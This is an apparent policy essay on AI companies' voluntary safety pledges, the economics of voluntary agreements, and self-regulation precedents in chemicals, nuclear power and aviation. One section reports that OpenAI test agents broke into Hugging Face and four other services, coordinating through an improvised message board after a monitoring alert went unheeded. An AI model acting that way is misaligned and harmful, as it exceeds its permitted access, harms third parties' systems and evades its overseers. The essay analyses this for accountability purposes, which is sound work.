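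On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its main explanation was that governments and competitors hadn't adopted the strict safeguards it had hoped to see by the time models became really dangerous. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower studies in real laboratories didn't establish that the risk was high, and newer models were available before the studies ended.

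*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, adds an argument in the company's favour. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that openness about a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. They also point out that the promise was never absolute, since a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

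Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed the rule before the rule required it to stop, and no public evidence shows that it released a model the old policy would have forbidden. But a promise to pause is meant to bind the company even when competitors don't pause. If it lapses when competition gets fierce, it binds the company only when pausing would have been easy anyway. The Seoul wording about not developing or deploying a model also makes no exception for competitors' behaviour, though each company sets its own thresholds and can probably stay within the wording by moving them.

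Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it said it had been able to introduce at reasonable cost. Protecting against state hackers would be far more expensive, and Anthropic moved that measure to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases, and to grade itself on a list of safety goals that it did not consider binding. By the end of May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. It published a marked-up comparison each time, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

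The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI made that change in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's retreat, which Williams and Freund had worried other companies would treat as an excuse. The companies seem to have been responding to the same competition rather than copying Anthropic.

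### What the safety indices find

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the best-known index of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using public documents and a survey that some companies answered. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, where 4 is an A. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) provides grades from a year earlier for comparison.

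| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies in both editions scored slightly higher in 2026, even though four of those six had weakened their promises to pause. The index covers a lot of everyday practice, such as testing and reporting, and companies can do more of this while promising less about what they would do in an emergency. The increases are also small enough that a change of graders or questions could explain them.

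The index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company can lose credit for not supporting a ban it never promised to support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share the institute's worries about advanced AI, and quotes Mistral's complaint that the method penalises open models. The graders also have to take companies' documents at face value. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+, but they don't affect simple facts such as whether Mistral has published a framework.

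Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the graders, said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of policies that mostly allow for exceptions, and later events partly contradict it. OpenAI paused work on Astra when the model crossed the company's critical threshold for hacking, as ITPro noted in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In November Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. So companies will sometimes stop without an unconditional promise, but outsiders can't predict when they will do so next, and much of the promise's value was in making that predictable.

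### The access promised to Britain

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At his summit at Bletchley Park that November, several AI companies agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

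Companies were slow to provide this access. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to access before release. None of the announcements had specified how early a company should hand over a model, for how long, or with which safeguards turned off, so a company could delay for months without clearly breaking its promise.

The British institute's access to models improved after its American partner signed written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and the two institutes began testing models together. By 2026 the British institute could publish its results on Mythos Preview within weeks of the model's announcement. The written agreements probably helped because they named the parties and defined the work, where previously there had been only a politician's announcement. The companies also had more to gain once the institute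 had skilled testers who could find flaws for them.

The improvement may not last, because reports in September 2026 said both companies would withhold new models from the institute. Bengio had welcomed the Seoul commitments but warned that such promises would eventually need to be backed by formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI promised in 2023 to test new models before releasing them. During such testing in the summer of 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face announced the breach in mid-July without knowing whose model was responsible. The agents had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more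 capable unreleased model. Nine days later it disclosed that the agents had also broken into four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

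OpenAI did in a sense ignore a warning, as the headline suggests, but the known warning came from software, and the staff on duty misjudged it. No public account describes employees urging managers to stop the test and being overruled. Overruled employees would suggest that OpenAI knowingly put speed before safety, while a misjudged alert suggests that its staff had no clear rule about when to stop. The second explanation fits the available account better, but that account comes from OpenAI itself. It concerns a decision made the day after the company began its limited release of GPT-5.6, when staff were presumably busy, though nothing public connects the decision to the launch.

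It is hard to name a published promise that OpenAI broke. The 2023 commitments mostly cover what a company does before it releases a model, and this model caused its damage before release. The Future of Life Institute had pointed out the same gap, using evidence it collected before the breach. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders tested one model only after it had been widely used inside the company. It had also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The six signatories of the September accord promised that their models would not break into other people's systems, which fills part of the gap, at least in writing.

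OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the June alert, since outsiders could hardly have discovered it. Its later handling of Astra also compares well with its decision in June, when a few people had to decide quickly whether strange behaviour was serious enough to stop a test. For Astra, the company had defined a threshold in advance, and it paused when the model crossed it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Astra decision came after a public embarrassment that would have made any company more careful. But it still suggests that a promise with a defined trigger is easier to keep under pressure than a general intention to be safe.

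### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies best keep the promises that take little money or effort. In the White House audit, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but only five had reported their safety tests. Both promises are specific and anyone can check them, often in the same document, but a list of abilities is good advertising, while a safety test costs money and may produce an embarrassing result. All 16 had also joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the American testing institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

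The ratings of cost, clarity and visibility in this table are rough judgements. The counts come from the audit, METR's list and the 2026 index.

| Promise | Record | Cheap? | Specific? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 of 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework by early 2025 | 12 of 20 | Fairly | Yes | Yes |
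| Report safety tests | 5 of 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test for every danger listed in 2023 | 2 of 16 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | No | No | Hardly |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Weakened by 4 companies | No | Partly | Partly |

Making a promise specific and visible isn't enough to ensure that companies keep it. The promise to reward people for reporting flaws is both, yet half of the companies had published no sign of offering such rewards for AI systems. But when a promise is manageable, a clear description and a date do seem to help. The best example is the Seoul frameworks, which nine companies published within about ten months, having never published one before.

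Promises that are easy to keep are harder to separate from those that companies had already planned to keep, because companies tend to do easy things without being asked. OpenAI had published a report on GPT-4's abilities and risks four months before it promised the White House such reports. Three of the 12 Seoul frameworks already existed. Governments that draft promises with companies should expect such promises, since a company will most readily offer what it already does.

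If the same pattern holds for the September accord, the six signatories will set up their internal teams and board committees fairly quickly, because these are easy to set up and announce. They will probably be slower to hire auditors who might criticise them, and outsiders may never learn what those auditors find. The promise that models won't break into other systems is the hardest to keep. After the Hugging Face incident, people learned who was responsible only when OpenAI told them.

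## When can a voluntary agreement achieve as much as a law?

A company has a good reason to keep an expensive promise if it expects a more expensive law otherwise. Economists developed this theory mainly for pollution, because governments signed many voluntary agreements with polluters in the 1990s. In the theory, a voluntary agreement can achieve as much as a law, but usually only when the law would probably have passed without the agreement.

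### What a threat is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gave the standard account. A regulator offers a company a deal. If the company provides a level of protection a, no law will follow. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and complying with that law costs the company L. The deal costs V(a) for certain, so a company that cares only about money accepts it when

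V(a) ≤ p × L.

The same protection usually costs less under a voluntary agreement than under a law, because the company can choose its own methods and has less paperwork.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would require level 10 on some scale of protection. Reaching level a costs the company a² under the law, so L is 100. Under a deal, it costs only 0.8 × a². The highest level the company will accept is the one at which 0.8 × a² equals 100 × p. The regulator can also refuse a deal. If it values protection in proportion to its level, a chance p of getting level 10 is worth 10p to it, so it will accept any level above 10p.

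| Chance of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 |

The middle column shows the level of protection the company offers if it makes the final offer, and the right-hand column shows the level the regulator can get if it makes the offer instead. At a 50% chance of a law, having the regulator make the offer adds almost three levels of protection. Raising the chance to 80% while the company still makes the offer adds about as much.

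The right-hand figure is always higher, so there is always a deal that both sides prefer to waiting. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of their paper, proved this for a single company. In the example, a company facing a 50% chance of a law expects to pay 50, but it could provide level 5 for certain at a cost of only 20. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) adds that officials avoid the effort of getting a law passed.

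The fact that a government and a company have reached an agreement is not evidence that the agreement is good. If a law has a 20% chance of passing, both sides would sign a deal that provides a fifth of the protection the law would have required. Segerson and Miceli found that a greater threat of legislation generally produces more protection, and that a strong enough threat makes the ideal level possible but doesn't guarantee it.

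The September 2026 accord looks like a deal from the middle column, since it lets each company define the controls that its auditors will check. The threat of legislation behind it was also weak, because Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed guardrails. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to weak voluntary schemes when political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. If that is what happened in September, the public lost little from the accord, because there was no law for it to replace.

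### How a promise can prevent a law

A company's promises may themselves make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that political campaigns take up the public's time and money. If companies already provide part of what a campaign could win, the rest may not be worth campaigning for. Companies can therefore prevent a strict law by doing somewhat more than they otherwise would. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies released less toxic waste where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

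Fleckinger and Glachant apply the same idea to officials deciding how hard to push for a law. The more protection a company already provides, the less a law would add, and the less effort officials will put into passing one.

The invented example shows how a company could exploit this. Suppose officials would push hard enough to give a law a 50% chance, and each level of protection the company provides beforehand lowers that chance by five percentage points. If the company voluntarily provides level 4 first, the chance falls to 30%. Refusing a deal then has an expected cost of about 39, down from 50. The highest level of protection the regulator can get from the company therefore falls from 7.9 to about 7, so the public ends up with less protection even though the company looks more responsible.

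If the regulator couldn't make deals, the same early step would raise the public's expected protection from 5 to 5.8, because the company would keep providing level 4 even if the law failed. Fleckinger and Glachant reach the same general result, that self-regulation helps when the only alternative is a law but does harm when it weakens the government's position in a negotiation. They also show that self-regulation neither helps nor harms if officials' effort changes how strict a law would be but not its chance of passing.

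It is hard to tell whether AI companies' promises have made a law less likely. David Sacks thinks the September accord settled the matter, which is what a company hoping to prevent a law would want to hear. But Congress has bills before it now. Events probably affect the chance of a law much more than promises do. A few more intrusions like the one at Hugging Face could easily outweigh any goodwill from the accord.

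### Leaving the work to others

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so each company would prefer that the others make the effort needed to prevent it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies this problem with a game between two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units cut, so a firm that cuts 2 units pays $4. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax emissions at $4 per unit if the firms don't reach that target voluntarily.

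Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 and pay $32, leaving it with $64. If both join a voluntary scheme, each makes the same cut, pays no tax and keeps $96. But if only one joins, it has to cut all 4 units itself and earns $84, while the other firm does nothing and earns $100.

Since $84 is still better than $64, one firm will make the whole cut if it is sure that the other won't help. The firms therefore meet the target even though one of them free-rides, but cleaning up costs $16 in total, twice as much as if they had shared the work. Dawson and Segerson prove a similar result for any number of identical firms. Just enough firms join to make membership better than the tax, and none of them leaves, because one departure would trigger the tax for every firm. With a stricter target, it is also possible that no firm joins.

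Voluntary agreements are much more promising for clean air than for AI. One factory can make up for another's pollution by cutting its own further. But if six companies have similar models and five protect the weights perfectly, a thief can still steal from the sixth, and no extra effort by the other five will make up for it. The same is true if one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

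The AI companies also have little reason to think that one company's absence would lead to a law. Microsoft didn't sign the September accord, and there were no visible consequences for it or the other companies. In Dawson and Segerson's game, members stay in the agreement because they fear such consequences.

Companies that negotiate as a group may also agree on very little. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds a "toughest firm principle", under which the company with the most aggressive attitude to environmental controls essentially determines the outcome. That would help explain why the accord omits so much of what five of its six signatories had already promised Biden, though so would haste or a lack of interest at the White House.

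A threat against one company avoids free riding. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it couldn't leave the job to a competitor. Such threats can work within days, as the export controls on Anthropic did. But a company can compare accepting a deal with refusing it only if it knows the terms, which were unclear in June.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

In the examples so far, every company does what it agreed to do. Glachant (2004) drops this assumption because voluntary agreements are rarely legally binding. He finds that without it, voluntary agreements never achieve the ideal level of protection. They can still do better than a law in some cases, because lobbying distorts the law as well.

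The invented example can show how much checking matters. In its best case, the chance of a law is 80% and the agreement is on level 10. Suppose the company could secretly do nothing and outsiders would catch it only one time in four. If it cheated, it would then face only a 20% chance of a law, a quarter of 80%. A company that cares only about money would keep a promise of level 5 but break a promise of level 10. Poor checking therefore weakens the agreement as much as cutting the chance of a law from 80% to 20%.

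Checking and political pressure make each other more effective. This is a reason to worry most about the security of model weights, where the audit of the 2023 commitments found adequate public evidence for only a few companies. It is also an argument for funding testers and auditors even when no law is in sight, but an excellent audit achieves little if nothing happens to a company that fails it.

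### Why competitors cut safety

A company may believe a threat is real and still cut corners because it fears falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

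How much the teams dislike losing to one another also matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e, and it ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, to 1, where a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra risk ε of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price, which happens at

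s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table sets μ at 1, which makes cutting corners worth a lot compared with skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The table shows that sensible people who all fear a disaster can still make one likely, and that the risk rises with more teams and more hostility. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the true value of μ or e. With μ at 5, all four cases would be perfectly safe.

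Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows the others' skill. The leader can then match its safety precautions to its lead over the runner-up, staying careful if it is far ahead but taking almost no precautions if it is barely ahead. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

This complicates the case for measuring how far ahead American companies are. An official estimate that the best Chinese model is eight months behind gives them room to be careful, but an estimate of three months might lead them to hurry. The companies can also see from public benchmarks how close they are to each other, whether or not governments publish anything. Secrecy would not solve this, since it also makes companies less able to trust each other.

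The race model assumes a single finish line and teams restrained only by fear of a disaster. Real AI companies sell one model after another to customers who can leave or sue. They have also sometimes stopped, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with its next training run. So the race model describes a pressure on companies but probably overstates how much they yield to it.

### When careful companies can rely on each other

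Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They doubt that AI development has a definite finish line, and think it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also concede that being first may not be worth much. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research for free, and distillation has made this far easier since 2019. Their analysis applies only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

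Whether a company is careful then depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Another invented example illustrates this, with numbers for the value to a company of each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 4 |

Let t be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is worth 10t on average and cutting corners is worth 8t + 4(1 − t), so being careful is the better choice if t is more than two thirds. If both companies' estimates are above two thirds, both will be careful and neither will want to change. Both will cut corners if their estimates are below that, though each would prefer that they were both careful.

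Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust each other more, gain more when all are careful, lose less when they alone are careful, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more when all are careless. If exploiting a careful rival were worth 12 in the example instead of 8, no amount of trust would be enough. If a fine or lost customers reduced any careless company's payoff by 2, the trust required would fall from two thirds to one third. A law can therefore make voluntary cooperation easier even if it is much too weak to force anyone to be careful.

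Trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. Promises that depend on competitors' behaviour, as OpenAI's now do, can support cooperation because rivals can see that they won't benefit from being careless. Such promises can also make cooperation collapse if a company wrongly believes that a rival has cheated. Askell and colleagues point out that a willingness to forgive can stop one mistake from setting off a cycle of distrust, and that cooperation is generally easier when companies deal with each other many times.

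They also warn that an unclear agreement makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken it. The September accord has this problem. The auditors it requires report to each company's own board, so competitors learn nothing that would justify more trust. The signatories could fix this with little effort by sharing their audit results at their regular meetings. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, but Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

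### How well the theory fits AI in 2026

Some of the theory fits AI well. There are only a few leading companies, they deal with each other constantly, and they respond to political pressure. Several weakened their safety promises in 2025 and 2026, after the threat of a strict federal law receded, as Segerson and Miceli's account would predict. The companies mostly blamed competition, and both explanations could be true.

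The assumption that the harm is known fits AI safety badly. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions and choose a target, but there is no comparable scale of AI safety on which a law could set a required level. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a way around one model's safeguards was serious. A company may also sincerely but wrongly believe that it is doing enough. Askell and colleagues note that companies can fail to cooperate without meaning to, and the OpenAI staff who let a test continue after an alert in June seem to be an example.

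The technology is also changing quickly. At the rate the British institute estimated in February 2026, AI's hacking abilities grow almost sixfold in a year, so safeguards that were adequate when a company promised them may soon be inadequate. This is an argument for voluntary agreements, because companies can revise them much faster than Congress can amend a law. But the company also decides whether to strengthen or weaken its commitments.

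In the pollution games, failure is also temporary, because if the firms miss the target, the regulator imposes the tax and the air gets cleaner. But a law passed after someone has stolen a model's weights won't get them back, so the threat of a later law is a poor substitute for protection when the harm can't be undone.

The threat of regulation also works only if companies can remove it by agreeing to a deal, and no single American official can promise that. The president can sign an accord, but Congress writes federal laws, the states write their own, and the European Union's AI Act applies whatever the White House decides. Stahn notes in *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation* that a threatened law has to pass a legislature before anyone can enforce it. Companies know this, so a president who opposes regulation has little to threaten them with or offer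 them.

Not all AI companies dread a law, either. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation of every frontier developer, presumably because it would restrain its competitors too. In the invented example, if a company expected a law to cost it 50 instead of 100, an 80% chance of that law would lead it to provide no more protection than a 40% chance of a law costing 100. The threat of a law gives no incentive to a company that would welcome it, so that company's good behaviour must have some other cause.

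*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management* (Segerson, 2013), a review of the economic research, concludes that voluntary schemes can work in some settings if they are carefully designed, but probably won't otherwise. Among AI companies' promises, giving government testers early access to a model comes closest to meeting the conditions for success. Officials know whether they have received the model, each company has to provide its own, and the government can respond quickly to a refusal. Protecting weights from thieves is nearly the opposite, because outsiders can barely check it and one careless company can undo the work of all the others.

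## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

Other industries have regulated themselves for long enough to provide some evidence on the theory. The American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each started a voluntary program around 1990. Nuclear power companies have inspected one another since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and aircraft manufacturers do much of the government's safety certification themselves.

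### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans grew suspicious of the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

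The codes specified what companies had to do but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

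In 2000, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the programme had worked. It used figures for 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which federal law makes manufacturers report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

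Members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but this does not show that the programme worked, because non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace.

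King and Lenox blame opportunism. Members polluted more than similar companies from the start, and membership made them look respectable even though the association had never expelled anyone. The association was also protecting the industry's reputation rather than the air and water, and good publicity can improve a reputation without any change in emissions.

If dirty companies are more likely to join, comparing members with non-members may make the programme look responsible for pollution problems its members already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking at why each company joined. In a hypothetical example from their working paper, local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, and Dow joins partly for that reason. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a participant too, for reasons unrelated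 to its own pollution. Such plants allow a fairer comparison, as long as improvements in New Jersey don't spread to Louisiana.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participating in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The figure depends on the method, and their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a rise of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, only in some versions of the analysis. Neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution.

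The same economists got a much better result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched participants with similar plants, the estimated benefit was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies have more reason to prevent accidents than pollution, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

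From 2005 the association required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Critics had long asked for this. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants to ask nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public, and only 58% responded.

Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members and non-members at 821 plants before and after certification was introduced, and found no discernible effect. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants, and suggests that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest. For pollution, a more likely explanation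 is that the auditors certified management systems, so a company could have excellent procedures and still emit as much as before.

Outside certification may work better elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than other plants did. But those plants chose to seek certification, so they may already have been keener to improve.

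### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. Companies that joined set their own goals and received publicity and a certificate. There was no penalty for refusing or dropping out. By 1994, a year early, the national total had fallen to half its 1988 level.

The EPA's final record of the programme presents it as a great success (EPA 1999). It reports that 1,294 of the 10,167 eligible companies joined. The EPA could measure the pledges of 779 companies against the 1988 figures, and 593 of those companies kept their pledges. Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% for other companies.

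The agency's own figures also show that participants were already ahead before the program began, which is the main reason for doubt. The yearly rates in this table are calculated from the totals in the final record.

| | Average fall per year, 1988–1990 | Average fall per year, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that later joined | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Companies that never joined | 3.6% | 8.5% |

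Both groups sped up once the programme began, the participants by 3.8 percentage points and the others by 4.9. If joining had made the difference, participants should have sped up more. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, had raised the same problem. It found that 40% of the reductions claimed by 1992 had happened before the programme existed, and that 26% came from companies outside it. Nobody had verified the companies' figures, and some reductions reported in the wider inventory were not real. For example, one Virginia plant's reported methanol releases fell from 6.1 million to 2.4 million pounds because it had changed how it estimated them.

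This is a selection effect, because the companies that volunteer differ from the rest in ways that also affect the result. A company that already plans to replace a toxic solvent loses nothing by promising to do so and gets a certificate. Its emissions then fall, but they would have fallen anyway. Large polluters also had more to gain from good publicity. Among the roughly 500 companies with the largest releases, 64% joined, compared with less than 14% of smaller ones. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies also volunteered to get gentler treatment from inspectors, deter boycotts and head off regulation.

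A voluntary programme can look more or less effective than it is because companies choose whether to join. It looks better if the companies that join were going to improve anyway, and worse if they have the hardest problems to fix, as Responsible Care's members may have had. This selection also affects the audit of AI companies' 2023 commitments, since the companies that signed first were probably more careful already.

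Economists disagree about how much the 33/50 programme reduced releases after allowing for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the decline in releases to a trend unrelated to the programme. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (by a different Khanna), studied individual plants and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

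A company counted as a participant in the programme even if only one of its plants took part. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) therefore compares 2,034 plants that all belonged to participating companies. Plants that made their own commitment did no better at cutting pollution than sister plants that hadn't. This comparison removes many differences between companies, but it could miss a real effect if head offices responded to the programme by cutting pollution at all their plants.

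The programme looks more effective when the chemicals it targeted are compared with others. Releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 47% between 1990 and 1995, while those of other chemicals in the inventory fell by 25%. A ban on two of the 17, which damage the ozone layer, explains part of the gap, but releases of the other 15 still fell by 40%. The EPA thinks the programme also influenced companies that never joined, which would explain why participants don't stand out. But companies may have been preparing for the new limits on toxic air pollution in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The programme probably helped, but by much less than the headline figure suggests.

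### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Power companies feared that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends time at each plant, watches the crews work and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a private meeting of chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more.

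The plants became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. Joseph Rees, who published a detailed study of INPO in 1994, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, he also noted that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

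Peer pressure did not always work. INPO spent years criticising the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without getting enough change. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at once, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after 1979 and stationed more inspectors at plants. Owners had a financial reason to run their reactors better too, since a reactor that keeps shutting down earns less. Even together, INPO and the commission failed to notice damage developing at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving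 only a thin inner lining.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers can't legally sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, so aircraft certification isn't self-regulation in the same sense. But the FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything, and Congress has long allowed it to delegate checks to the manufacturers' staff. At Boeing, the unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50.

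The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Bad sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development but had not fully explained the change in its certification documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

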